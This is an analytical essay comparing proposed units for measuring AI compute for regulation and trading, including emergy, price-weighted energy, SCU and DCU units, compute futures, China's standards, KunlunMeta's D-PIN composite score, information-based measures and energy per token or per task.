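The American ecologist Howard Odum weighted energy for quality by how much energy had gone into producing it. His *Environmental Accounting* (1996) defines emergy as the total energy of one kind, usually sunlight, that nature and people have used up directly and indirectly to make something. The unit of emergy is the solar emjoule. If a power station burns three joules of coal to produce one joule of electricity, and other inputs are negligible, a joule of electricity has three times the emergy of a joule of coal.

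Exergy measures how much work energy can do, whereas emergy measures the energy used to produce it. Waste in production therefore raises emergy. If a power station burned six joules of coal instead of three to produce the same electricity, the electricity's emergy would double, but a chip could do no more computation with it.

In *Embodied Energy and Economic Valuation* (1980), Robert Costanza asked whether energy could explain economic value. He added up the energy that American industries used directly and through their suppliers, and compared it with the dollar value of their output. The two matched closely across most industries once he included the energy needed for workers' consumption and government services.

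Economists objected that Costanza's method produced some of the match by itself, because it traced energy from industry to industry through tables of dollar transactions. They also objected that energy is only one scarce input, alongside labour, skill, land and materials. Even Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who insisted that physical laws limit growth, rejected the idea that energy determines value.

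Computing supports the economists' view. In the earlier example, electricity came to only about a seventh of an H100's rent. Adding the energy used to make the chip would explain some of the rest, but it would not account for the engineers who designed the chip or the shortage of factories able to make it.

### How price weights bring money back in

Cleveland, Kaufmann and Stern accepted that joules of different fuels are not equally useful, but they proposed weighting fuels by price rather than exergy. In *Aggregation and the Role of Energy in the Economy* (2000), they argued that exergy captures only one property of a fuel, while buyers also care about how clean, safe, storable and easy to use it is. Prices reflect all of these at least roughly, so a fuel that costs more per joule should get a larger weight.

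Suppose a company uses 100 GWh of electricity and 100 GWh of gas in a year. Electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and gas 3 cents, so a unit of gas counts as a quarter of a unit of electricity. The next year the company uses the same amounts, but gas has risen to 6 cents.

| | Plain energy | Exergy | Price weights, gas at 3 cents | Price weights, gas at 6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
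| Gas | 100 | 93 | 25 | 50 |
| **Total** | **200** | **193** | **125** | **150** |

The weighted total rises by 20 per cent although neither meter reading has changed. A company just under a limit of 140 units would exceed it because of a change in the gas market.

Cleveland, Kaufmann and Stern favoured a more careful method, an index that weights the percentage change in each fuel by its share of total spending. This index doesn't change if the quantities stay the same, but the effect of a change in quantities still depends on prices. If the company used 10 per cent more electricity and 10 per cent less gas, the index would rise by about 6 per cent at the lower gas price and about 3 per cent at the higher one. The index also measures change from a starting point, so it doesn't directly give an amount that a regulator can add up across sites.

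This trade-off is reasonable for studying a national economy, where the researcher wants to measure economic usefulness. But a regulator who chose energy to avoid the drift of prices would bring that drift back through the weights. Weighting types of chip by their rental prices would have the same effect, so hardware weights need to be based on physical properties or tests to stay independent of the market.

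### Kilowatt-hours as money for machines

Growing trade between AI systems has revived interest in energy as money. Lin and Lin (2026), in *RSDM*, expect software agents to buy data and computing from each other across borders in many tiny payments. They describe "power tokens", digital coins that each entitle the holder to a fixed amount of electricity, usually one kilowatt-hour. Since AI turns electricity into computing and computing into results, they consider the kilowatt-hour a reasonable basis for pricing within the AI economy.

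Lin and Lin, however, call electricity "far from an optimal option" as a universal measure of value. Its price varies with the hour, region, fuel and government subsidies. Nobody can yet store it cheaply on a large scale, and sending it long distances wastes some of it. An electricity-backed token issued in one country would therefore be hard to redeem in another. Lin and Lin also reject tokens backed by computing power, because new hardware keeps reducing their value. They prefer money backed by metals such as gold. Their "redeemable self-decaying money" would entitle its holder to slightly less metal each day, to pay for storage.

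Most of these objections matter much less for a unit of account in regulation. Nobody has to store or redeem the kilowatt-hours in a report, and a company that records 240 GWh in Texas and 240 GWh in Norway used the same amount of energy at both sites, even if the prices differed. The objection about computing power is harder to set aside, because a unit whose meaning changes with each generation of chips is a problem for a threshold as well as a currency.

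*Compute As Money*, a 2025 blog post, considers whether computing itself could become money once AI can do most kinds of work. Hardware does badly on the usual criteria for money because it wears out and is hard to divide or move. Cloud computing credits do better because they are easy to divide and a provider could let customers transfer them, though other providers would probably not accept them. Neither hardware nor credits are fungible, which would require that any unit could replace any other. Even two identical chips can perform differently depending on their memory, network, location and the time of day.

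## Can one unit compare different chips?

Exergy does not measure how good a chip is, so a unit for mixed fleets has to account for hardware quality. The usual method is to pick a reference machine and express every other machine as a multiple of it. H100-equivalents do this using only peak speed. Companies that sell or trade computing have proposed other units, some of which also factor in memory, network links and power.

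### Hours on a reference machine

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey these units in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* before proposing their own. They report that the Chicago futures exchange CME Group and Silicon Data, a company that tracks chip rents, have a "standardized compute unit" (SCU), defined as one H100 running for an hour at 16 bits, with preset factors for converting other chips. The Beijing company DataCanvas bills customers in a "degree of compute" (DCU), named after the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. One DCU is 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits for one hour.

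The two units convert easily:

$$1\ \text{SCU} = 989 \times 10^{12} \times 3{,}600 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$
$$1\ \text{DCU} = 312 \times 10^{12} \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An SCU is therefore 3.17 DCU, and an H100 at its peak rate completes a DCU in 19 minutes. The 312 trillion figure is the A100's peak rate, so a DCU is effectively an A100-hour.

Both units are just fixed numbers of rated operations. A comparison based only on peak speed leaves out the H200's faster memory. A preset factor could account for it, but someone would need a rule for setting that factor. DataCanvas takes its conversion factors from benchmarks of particular workloads and separately counts the tokens a job produces.

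Li and colleagues found at least five different units called SCU. At Tianyi Cloud, part of China Telecom, an SCU is a reference chip's speed multiplied by its bandwidth, and the conversion for other chips changes with the task. Readers can't interpret a report of "1,000 SCU" unless the operator states which SCU it used.

Reference machines also go out of date. Amazon once rated its cloud servers against a 1.0–1.2 gigahertz processor from 2006 or 2007, but hardware changed so quickly that the company switched to counting virtual processors.

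COIL, one proposal in the survey, defines its unit as 20 kilowatt-hours of accelerated computing that an independent certifier has confirmed, excluding idle time and cooling. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, one unit is about 14 hours on an H100. Like any plain energy measure, COIL would give less efficient chips more units for the same number of operations.

### Futures that need no conversion

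In a futures contract, a buyer and a seller agree today on the price of something they will settle later. In May, CME Group (2026) announced that it would launch compute futures based on Silicon Data's daily rental prices. In August, CME Group (2026) set the launch for 5 October, pending regulatory review, and described two separate contracts. One tracks the rent of an H100, and the other tracks the rent of a B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips. Each contract represents a month's rent.

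Li and colleagues ended their search on the planned launch day and still list the approval as pending. They give the contract size as 730 chip-hours, equivalent to one chip running for an average month, and say that earlier versions of the contract were sized in SCU. Neither of CME's announcements mentions the SCU. On 3 September, Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk announced rival futures for the same two generations of chips, also subject to approval.

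These contracts settle in cash against the rent of a named chip, so nobody has to decide how many H100-hours a B200-hour is worth. A regulator could divide one chip's rent by the other's to get a conversion factor, but the factor would change with market prices, as any price-based weight does.

### What China's standards measure

Chinese officials already total the country's computing capacity in one unit, exaFLOP/s ($10^{18}$ operations per second). According to Li and colleagues, operators report every quarter, and officials convert the capacity of all kinds of processors to a theoretical peak at 32-bit precision and add up the results. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and network meters.

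The total depends heavily on the choice of 32 bits. An exaFLOP/s takes about 15,000 H100s if officials use the chip's rated 32-bit peak, but about 1,000 if they use its 16-bit peak.

China issued two relevant standards in 2026. YD/T 6693, a telecommunications industry standard in force since 1 June, lists indicators for describing the capability of different types of hardware in a computing network. GB/T 47514, a national standard on metering distributed computing, takes effect on 1 November. The "T" in each name marks a recommended standard, which is voluntary unless another rule requires it.

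Li and colleagues describe GB/T 47514 in two conflicting ways, so it is unclear what the standard covers. In one place, they say it covers measurements of running machines and a way to put different hardware on one scale. In another, they class it with the national statistics, as a count of theoretical peaks with no correction for running conditions. They also say that someone still has to buy the full texts and compare them with their own unit. Until that is done, their account is only weak evidence on whether China has an official quality-adjusted unit.

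### A standards body or a dispatcher

Friedman argues in *The Compute Market Is Building in the Wrong Order* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should define the unit. He points out that gas traders can deal in British thermal units because NIST developed the calibration standards for the meters. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named NIST among the bodies that should help a financial market for compute mature.

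Friedman's unit would be a weighted composite of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and energy efficiency, each measured relative to a fixed reference machine. NIST would publish the weights, along with benchmarks for checking that a seller delivered what was in the contract. Friedman expects the industry to argue over whether memory bandwidth should get 25 or 30 per cent, and thinks the argument would be productive.

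Friedman's reason is that a contract named after a chip becomes outdated when the chip does. If a supplier sells H100 time twelve months ahead and the market moves to B200s in the eighth month, the supplier still has a contract tied to a declining benchmark, with no agreed ratio for converting H100-hours into B200-hours. He expected exchanges to build chip-specific contracts anyway and the common unit to come later, "after some pain". CME's two contracts fit that forecast.

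A reader commented under the essay that the kilowatt-hour became interchangeable because grid operators such as PJM, in the eastern United States, dispatched gas, nuclear and wind power as one supply, not because NIST published a specification. The reader suggests that a scheduler could do the same for computing by sending each request to any free chip while guaranteeing response time, throughput and availability. Contracts would then specify the service rather than the chip. The reader limits the claim to inference and concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because software tuned for one chip may run badly on another.

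The reader may well be right about trading. A regulator needs less, because it only has to compare the entries in a ledger, not swap them. The electricity analogy supports Friedman on that narrower question. Utilities metered kilowatt-hours long before large grids pooled their power stations, and a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm was the same amount of energy as one from a coal plant, with or without a dispatcher. A dispatcher for computing would guarantee equal service without showing how much computing went into it, since two operators could meet the same response time with very different amounts of hardware.

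### The D-PIN unit

Li and colleagues have gone furthest in building the kind of composite Friedman describes. They work for KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company developing D-PIN, a network of small AI data centres in city buildings. They test their unit on KunlunMeta's equipment.

A chip's score is

$$S = 0.35\,\frac{F}{F_0} + 0.20\,\frac{M}{M_0} + 0.25\,\frac{B}{B_0} + 0.15\,\frac{I}{I_0} + 0.05\,E$$

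$F$ is the dense peak rate at 16 bits, $M$ the memory capacity, $B$ the memory bandwidth and $I$ the bandwidth of the links to other chips. The zeros mark the H100's values. $E$ is the chip's peak operations per joule divided by the H100's. The weights add to 1, so an H100 scores 1.

The table applies the formula to data-sheet figures. AMD's MI300X competes with the H100, and the MI308X is a version of it for China with most of the arithmetic capacity removed. Huawei's Ascend 910B is an older chip from the same family as the one in the CloudMatrix.

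| Chip | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Links | Operations per joule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight* | *35%* | *20%* | *25%* | *15%* | *5%* | |
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| MI300X | 1.32 | 2.40 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.55 |
| MI308X | 0.24 | 2.40 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.12 |
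| Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

*All values relative to the H100. The Ascend 910B's arithmetic is an outside estimate, because Huawei has not published it.*

Unlike H100-equivalents, the composite rates the H200 above the H100. It also raises the H20's rating from 0.15 to 0.75 and puts the MI308X above the H100, despite the MI308X having less than a quarter of the H100's arithmetic throughput. These ratings may be fair for a site that answers users' requests, but not for one that trains large models.

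Li and colleagues base the weights on what they call industry experience. They have a method for fitting the weights to measurements but have not yet run it on a full dataset.

### From a rating to deliverable compute

D-PIN then adjusts the chips' total score for conditions at the site. The result is meant to be deliverable compute, what the machines can supply to a job in practice:

$$S_{avail} = \eta \times \delta_T \times \delta_F \times (1 - \delta_L) \times \sum S$$

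The topology factor $\eta$ accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data. Li and colleagues derive its upper limit from the number of operations a job does for each byte it exchanges. In their example, eight H100s with links of 900 gigabytes per second pass data around a ring, and each exchanges about 514 gigabytes of useful data per second. Each chip can do 989 trillion operations per second, so a job must do at least 1,923 operations per byte to use the chips' full speed. A job that does 1,000 operations per byte can use at most 52 per cent of it.

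A D-PIN site starts with a declared factor, which tests then correct. The declared factor is 0.95 for eight fully connected chips, 0.75 for chips joined through ordinary server slots and 0.50 for machines linked over the public internet. On a server with eight H100s, exchanges of 2 gigabytes reached 93 per cent of the theoretical speed, while exchanges of 1 megabyte reached only 40 per cent. Training software usually groups its exchanges into pieces of about 25 megabytes, which reached 75 per cent. The same server could therefore count as 7.6 units using the declared factor, but about 6 using the speed measured for typical training exchanges.

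Chips slow down when they get too hot, so the heat factor $\delta_T$ is the chip's actual clock speed divided by its rated clock speed. The fault factor $\delta_F$ is the share of memory or of processing circuits still working, whichever is smaller. If the eight-H100 server runs at 90 per cent of its rated clock speed and has lost an eighth of its memory, its 7.6 units become $7.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.875 \approx 6.0$.

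Li and colleagues use the load factor inconsistently. They define $\delta_L$ as the occupied share of the machine, so a site that is 78 per cent busy has $1 - \delta_L$, or 22 per cent, of its capacity available. A scheduler needs that figure when placing the next job. But when they calculate a month's bill for a site that was 78 per cent busy, they multiply by 0.78 and call that $1 - \delta_L$. A reporting rule would need separate names for spare capacity and delivered computing.

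A cluster can deliver less compute than its chips are rated for. Li and colleagues cite a study of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba, where engineers found that many idle chips were unusable because their server had no spare processors or because they were in the wrong part of the network. More chips were held back as safety reserves, and only 68 per cent of the capacity was allocated until Alibaba changed its scheduling.

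Even so, deliverable compute is a risky basis for a legal threshold on capacity. An operator could slow its chips during measurement and speed them up afterwards. A data-sheet rating doesn't change with the cooling. The corrections are better suited to a report on continuing use, which covers what the machines did.

### Two scores for the same chip

Li and colleagues publish two sets of chip scores, one from the data-sheet formula and one from KunlunMeta's own benchmarks, which the company uses for its published ratings.

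| Chip | Data-sheet score | Benchmark score | Data sheet relative to benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 (by definition) | 0 |
| H200 | 1.26 | 1.14 | +10.5% |
| MI300X | 1.55 | 0.89 | +74.2% |
| Ascend 910B | 0.51 | 0.74 | −31.1% |
| MetaX C500 | 0.47 | 0.68 | −30.9% |

One MI300X is equivalent to three of Huawei's Ascend chips by data sheet, but to only 1.2 by benchmark. Using benchmarks instead of data sheets lowers the relative ratings of the two American companies' chips and raises those of the Ascend and the C500, another Chinese chip.

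Li and colleagues take the differences as proof that data sheets cannot measure deliverable compute. They checked the main data-sheet inputs and argue that faulty parameters therefore cannot explain the differences. But their check does not rule out faulty weights, and different weights might close the gaps.

No weighting of the five properties could reproduce the MI300X's benchmark score of 0.89. AMD's chip matches or beats the H100 on all five, to within half a per cent, so any weighted average comes out at about 1 or higher. Either the software KunlunMeta ran on the chip used it poorly, or the benchmarks depend on something the formula leaves out. To reproduce the scores of the two Chinese chips, more than half of the total weight would have to go to memory capacity, the property on which they come closest to the H100.

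Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they cannot reproduce the benchmark scores. KunlunMeta has not released the workloads, batch sizes or raw results, and Li and colleagues list the calibration report as still to be archived. A company that rents out Chinese chips has a commercial interest in rating them highly. That interest is not evidence of bias, but it is a good reason for a regulator not to adopt the figures as they stand.

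Li and colleagues mix the two kinds of score at their test site in Shanghai's Zhangjiang district, which has ten servers with eight chips each and a total of 59.5 units. The H20 and MI308X servers have no benchmark results, so they use data-sheet scores for those servers and benchmark scores for the rest. As a result, the MI308X server counts for 8.50 units, while the MI300X server, which has the same memory and more than five times the arithmetic capacity, counts for 6.76. They warn against comparing the two rows. Using data-sheet scores throughout would give a total of 54.4. The two totals differ by only 9 per cent because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

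### One kilowatt per unit, or three

The abstract of the D-PIN study gives the site's power as 3.02 kilowatts per unit, which is 180 kilowatts divided by 59.5 units. The 180 kilowatts is the capacity of the site's wiring and cooling, not the power it uses.

| Measurement boundary | Power | Power per unit | Unit-hours delivered per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design capacity of the site | 180 kW | 3.02 kW | 0.26 |
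| Estimated use of the whole site | 68 kW | 1.14 kW | 0.68 |
| Estimated use of the equipment | 54.5 kW | 0.92 kW | 0.85 |

None of the three rows contains a meter reading. Li and colleagues describe the 54.5 kilowatts as measured, but their working shows that they calculated it. They added up the chips' maximum rated power (36.8 kilowatts), multiplied by 1.4 to include the rest of the servers, and added 3 kilowatts for the network and storage. They then multiplied by a PUE of 1.25, the limit that Chinese policy sets for large new data centres, to get 68 kilowatts.

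The paper explains that actual use of 180 kilowatts would imply a PUE of 3.3, which China's rules don't allow, but it still uses 180 kilowatts in its headline figures and price formula. The formula puts the electricity for one unit-hour at 1.60 yuan. At 68 kilowatts, the same calculation gives 0.61 yuan.

The choice of compute unit matters as much as the boundary. The eighty chips at Zhangjiang total 59.5 D-PIN units but only about 31 H100-equivalents by peak 16-bit rate. The Zhangjiang equipment needs 0.92 kilowatts per D-PIN unit, while an eight-H100 server at 1.4 kilowatts per chip needs 1.47, so Zhangjiang looks far more efficient. Per H100-equivalent, it needs 1.76 kilowatts against the server's 1.4 and looks less efficient. The rankings differ because D-PIN gives so much credit for memory, and the site's Chinese-market chips have plenty of memory but little arithmetic capacity.

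### Weights decide the ranking

Which of two chips ranks higher can depend on the property measured. Huawei's Ascend 910B has 0.38 times the arithmetic performance of an Nvidia H100 and 0.48 times its memory bandwidth, while Nvidia's H20 has 0.15 times the H100's arithmetic performance and 1.19 times its memory bandwidth.

| Weights | Ascend 910B | H20 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% arithmetic, 10% bandwidth | 0.39 | 0.25 | Ascend 910B |
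| 30% arithmetic, 70% bandwidth | 0.45 | 0.88 | H20 |

The ranking reverses when arithmetic gets more than about 76 per cent of the weight. Both rows are reasonable, because a heavy weight on arithmetic suits training and one on bandwidth suits text generation. An official comparing the H20 with what Chinese buyers could get from Huawei would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data sheets, depending on which weights they used.

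The weights in a formula may not even be the weights it applies. Eric Kohlenberg proposed an SCU for a compute clearing house in May 2026, with 50 per cent for GPU speed, 10 for ordinary processors, 20 for memory capacity and 20 for memory bandwidth. As Li and colleagues report it, the formula adds the raw figures for an H100:

$$0.50 \times 989 + 0.10 \times 120 + 0.20 \times 80 + 0.20 \times 3{,}350 = 1{,}192.5$$

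The H100's total is 1,192.5, and dividing by that number sets the H100 equal to 1. Bandwidth contributes 670 of the total, or 56 per cent, and memory capacity about 1 per cent, although both have a nominal weight of 20, because bandwidth is measured in gigabytes per second, which gives a large number. An H200, which has the same processors as the H100, scores 1.25 in this unit but would score 1.02 if bandwidth were measured in terabytes per second. D-PIN avoids this dependence on the choice of units by dividing each property by the H100's value before adding.

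Fitting the weights to evidence looks like a way out. Li and colleagues propose choosing the weights $\alpha$ that minimise

$$\sum_j w_j \sum_i \left(\log s_{ij} - \log (v_i \cdot \alpha)\right)^2$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the measured speed of chip $i$ on task $j$ relative to an H100, and $v_i \cdot \alpha$ is the composite score. The logarithms make a 10 per cent error count the same for a large chip as for a small one. Chips with fast arithmetic usually have fast memory too, so the two weights are hard to estimate separately. Li and colleagues suggest merging the two properties when data are scarce and always publishing margins of error.

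The harder problem is choosing $w_j$, the importance of each task. Even with fitting, someone has to decide how much training counts relative to answering requests, and that decision largely determines the hardware weights. Fitting makes the decision easier to debate, since people can check what share of computing goes to each task, but the answer will change as the mix of work changes.

A weighted sum also lets any property make up for any other. In the D-PIN formula, 400 gigabytes of memory with no processor scores $0.20 \times 5 = 1.00$, the same as an H100. The scarcest resource limits the speed of a real job, so engineers model that speed with a minimum instead of a sum. But the minimum can only be calculated for a particular job, so it doesn't give a general score for the chip.

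### Changing the reference machine

Li and colleagues argue that it does not matter which chip counts as 1.00 and that the choice favours no manufacturer. But their proof covers only the case in which all five reference values change by the same proportion, which is almost never true of two real chips.

Keep D-PIN's weights and replace the H100 with the MI300X as the reference:

| Reference values | H100 | MI308X |
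|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| MI300X | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Round numbers | 0.99 | 1.06 |

The MI308X beats the H100 by 12 per cent on one reference and loses to it by 4 per cent on the other, with the same weights and data sheets. Li and colleagues concede elsewhere that an uneven change alters relative results. They would treat it as a new version of the unit, recompute every score and publish a conversion table. If a legal threshold used the unit, some companies could move in or out of scope on the day of the change.

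The last row uses the round numbers that they hope will one day replace the H100, such as 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and 100 gigabytes. They compare this to the redefinition of the kilogram, which since 2019 has been defined by a physical constant instead of a metal cylinder. Fixed numbers would outlast any product, but a regulator could get the same stability by writing the H100's values into law, since the formula works whether or not anyone still sells H100s.

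If the properties were each raised to the power of their weight and multiplied instead of added, the ratio between two chips would no longer depend on the reference. The MI308X, for example, would always score 0.75 of an H100. A device with memory but no computing ability would score zero, because a zero in any property makes the whole score zero. But Groq's LPU would also score zero, because it has no external memory, even though it can compute.

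### Logarithms do not add up

Sharma, Bidollahkhani and Kunkel (2025), in *AI Work Quantization Model*, combine hardware properties in a different way and have taxation in mind. They start from Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit and multiply it by an inefficiency factor. Present chips use millions of times the minimum, so nearly all of the result would come from that factor. They acknowledge that the details are hard to obtain in practice and turn to a score based on the speeds of processors, memory and storage:

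$$\text{score} = \frac{\log(1 + \text{sum of the speeds})}{\log(1 + 10^{18})}$$

The logarithm fits tiny devices and supercomputers on one scale from 0 to 1, but it makes the unit unsuitable for adding up computing across machines. If the speeds are in operations per second, a machine with a total of $10^{15}$ scores 0.83 and one with $10^{12}$ scores 0.67, so a thousandfold increase in computing raises the score by only a quarter. A hundred of the larger machines score 83 if their owner reports them separately and 0.94 if the owner reports them as one system. A tax on this score would collect very little from the biggest users.

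Sharma and colleagues also equate five of their workload units with 60 to 72 hours of human labour. Any such rate must depend on the task, since the same amount of computing may replace a week of translation work in one case and no human labour in another.

### Counting bits of information

Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, try to avoid hand-picked weights. They borrow from Claude Shannon, who in 1948 worked out how to measure the information that passes through a communication line regardless of what the messages mean. They treat a computation as such a line, with inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$.

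Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an 8-bit number with all values equally likely has 8. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about the output that disappears once the input is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

In an exact digital calculation, the input fully determines the output, so the last term is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. The "compute-channel capacity" is the highest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce.

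If a circuit adds two one-bit numbers and all inputs are equally likely, the sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The entropy of the output is $\frac{1}{4} \times 2 + \frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{4} \times 2 = 1.5$ bits. The inputs contain 2 bits, and the half-bit is lost because 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 give the same sum. Inputs that made all three sums equally likely would raise the entropy to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, the circuit's capacity. At a million additions per second, the circuit can handle about 1.58 million bits per second.

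The measure avoids several problems of FLOP. It treats floating-point and whole-number arithmetic alike. A multiplication by a known zero carries no information, so a chip gets no credit for skipping it. Random errors reduce mutual information, so a noisy analogue chip would score less than an exact one at the same speed. Wasted codes also lower the score. One 6-bit number format reaches 86 per cent of its possible entropy if it keeps several codes for "not a number", and 100 per cent without them.

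Calculating mutual information for a real chip is difficult, so Hawkins and Vuduc suggest approximating it as the smaller of an operation's total input and total output bit widths. They present this as a principled basis for TPP, which also weights operations by bit length. Interpreted this way, an H100's TPP of 15,800 is about 15,800 trillion bits per second.

The agreement is less exact than it looks. AI chips commonly multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and add the products to a 32-bit running total. Under this rule, an operation with a 32-bit output can carry up to 32 bits whichever inputs it uses, so the two precisions would count equally, as they do in the EU's training count. A regulator would have to specify which inputs and outputs belong to an operation.

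The same question becomes serious for larger calculations. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion steps. If each step has a 16-bit output, the steps have a combined capacity of up to 16 billion bits. Treated as a single operation, the same multiplication has only a million outputs, so its capacity is at most 16 million bits, a thousandth as much. Capacities add up when circuits work independently side by side, as Hawkins and Vuduc note, but not when one step feeds the next, as happens in most of the work in a neural network.

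Moving data also counts as computing in this framework, since copying is an operation whose output equals its input. This helps engineers, who could treat memory, links and arithmetic as stages of one channel and see which stage limits the flow, without having to decide how to weight them. But under a law that used this measure, a network switch would have a compute score. The American executive order raised the same difficulty when it counted assignments as operations.

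Before officials could use the measure, someone would need to define the boundary of an operation, agree on how to treat memory, and test the approximation on real chips. Hawkins and Vuduc limit their short preprint to exact digital computing, leave extensions to future work, and report no hardware measurements. Their unit could eventually replace the precision weights in a chip rating. It would be a poor measure of a finished job, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whether the model used a billion operations or a trillion to reach it.

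## Can the unit reflect what the computing achieves?

Composite units and information capacity describe what a machine can do, whether or not anyone uses the result. Other measures compare the energy used with the output. They differ mainly in what they count as output, which can be a token, a finished task, a correct answer to a test question, or intelligence in general. The more ambitious definitions of output are closer to what people want from AI, but they require more choices before anyone can report a number.

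### Tokens per joule

Servers already log the tokens they generate, so tokens per joule is the easiest of these measures to collect. Engineers often quote the inverse, joules per token. *Position* compiles figures for models of about 65 billion parameters running on H100s.

| Setup | Joules per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 8 requests at a time | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| 4-bit numbers, 8 requests at a time | 1.2 | 0.83 |
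| Compressed record of the conversation, 24 requests at a time | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| 4-bit numbers and compression together | 0.35 (projected) | 2.9 |

Software changes appear to triple the tokens an H100 produces per joule, a gain that its FLOP/s rating would not show. The figures come from separate experiments with different software, so they show only the rough size of the effect.

Tokens per joule doesn't measure the quality of the tokens, so a tiny model that produces nonsense would score very well. *Position* therefore treats token counts as comparable only at a fixed quality and standard of service. A saving counts only if the model's test scores stay within a stated tolerance and its response time doesn't get too long.

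The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Each model has its own vocabulary, so the same paragraph may take more tokens in one model than in another.

### A national token budget

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, want the token to do for AI what the kilowatt-hour does for energy planning, so that anyone can check supply against demand. They start from a high projection of the electricity that AI will use in the United States in 2028, 326 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a thousand GWh), and assume 0.0005 watt-hours per token:

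$$\frac{326 \times 10^{12}\ \text{Wh}}{5 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{Wh per token}} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{tokens a year}$$

The assumption amounts to 1.8 joules per token, since a watt-hour is 3,600 joules. Divided among eight billion people, the budget is about 225,000 tokens per person per day, roughly the length of a novel.

The result depends on the accuracy of the 1.8 joules per token. The paper gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token depending on the size of the model, which would put the budget between $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ and $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ tokens. The calculation also assumes that all the electricity goes to inference. If training takes 30 to 40 per cent, as the paper estimates it does now, the central figure falls to between $3.9 \times 10^{17}$ and $4.6 \times 10^{17}$ tokens.

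The same method fails badly on 2024. American AI used about 65 terawatt-hours that year, enough for 44,500 tokens per person per day worldwide at 1.8 joules each. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that the world consumed about 125 tokens per person per day, and conclude that hardware was scarce rather than energy. But the 65 terawatt-hours is an estimate of electricity that AI hardware actually used, so unused energy cannot explain the gap. If all 65 terawatt-hours had gone into the estimated tokens, each token would have taken about 640 joules, more than 350 times the assumed figure.

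Training can't account for a gap that large. The token estimate may be far too low. Google alone reported processing about 980 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025, some thirty times the daily rate that the paper gives for the whole world a year earlier, though Google's figure may include input tokens as well as output tokens. Alternatively, much of the electricity may go to work other than generating text. Until someone explains the gap, a regulator shouldn't convert a country's electricity use into tokens, or the reverse.

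### Energy per completed task

Someone who asks an AI system to fix a bug wants the bug fixed and doesn't care how many tokens that takes. The Green Software Foundation's *Beyond Watts*, a note by its executive director and not a formal position, compares two systems given the same request. One gets it right at once, while the other returns an incomplete answer, asks for clarification, calls more tools and eventually reaches the same result. The second system did more work if work is measured in tokens, even though both completed one task.

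The note proposes dividing energy by a "functional unit", a stated piece of useful work. The foundation already has an international standard for carbon, which adds the emissions from running a program to those from making its hardware and divides the sum by the functional unit. The foundation is also developing a version for energy alone.

Suppose a small model needs little energy for each token but reasons at length, while a larger model answers briefly. The figures are invented.

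| | Verbose model | Concise model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 0.5 joules | 1.0 joule |
| Tokens per joule | **2.0** | 1.0 |
| Tokens per answer | 2,000 | 400 |
| Energy per answer | 1,000 joules | 400 joules |
| Correct answers | 80% | 80% |
| Energy per correct answer | 1,250 joules | 500 joules |
| Correct answers per kWh | 2,880 | **7,200** |

The verbose model generates twice as many tokens per joule but uses two and a half times as much energy per task. An operator judged by tokens per joule could improve its score by switching to the verbose model, even though its electricity bill for the same tasks would rise.

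The ranking also depends on the task. On harder questions, where long reasoning helps, the verbose model might still get 80 per cent right while the concise one gets 30. The concise model would then use 1,333 joules per correct answer and rank below the verbose one.

The Green Software Foundation accepts that no single functional unit suits all of AI. For a customer-service system, engineers may want to know the energy per thousand tokens, while the company that runs it wants to know the energy per resolved complaint. The second unit also requires a definition of "resolved". If the company starts counting a complaint as resolved whenever the customer stops writing, energy per resolved complaint falls without any real improvement.

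### Accuracy per watt and per joule

Standard tests avoid some of this, because every system answers the same questions. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, used them to find out whether small models on people's own computers could take over work from data centres. They define two main scores:

$$\text{accuracy per watt} = \frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\text{average power}}$$

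$$\text{accuracy per joule} = \frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\text{average energy per query}}$$

The energy for a query is the power multiplied by the time the model takes to answer. Two other scores replace accuracy with a measure of how well the model predicts text.

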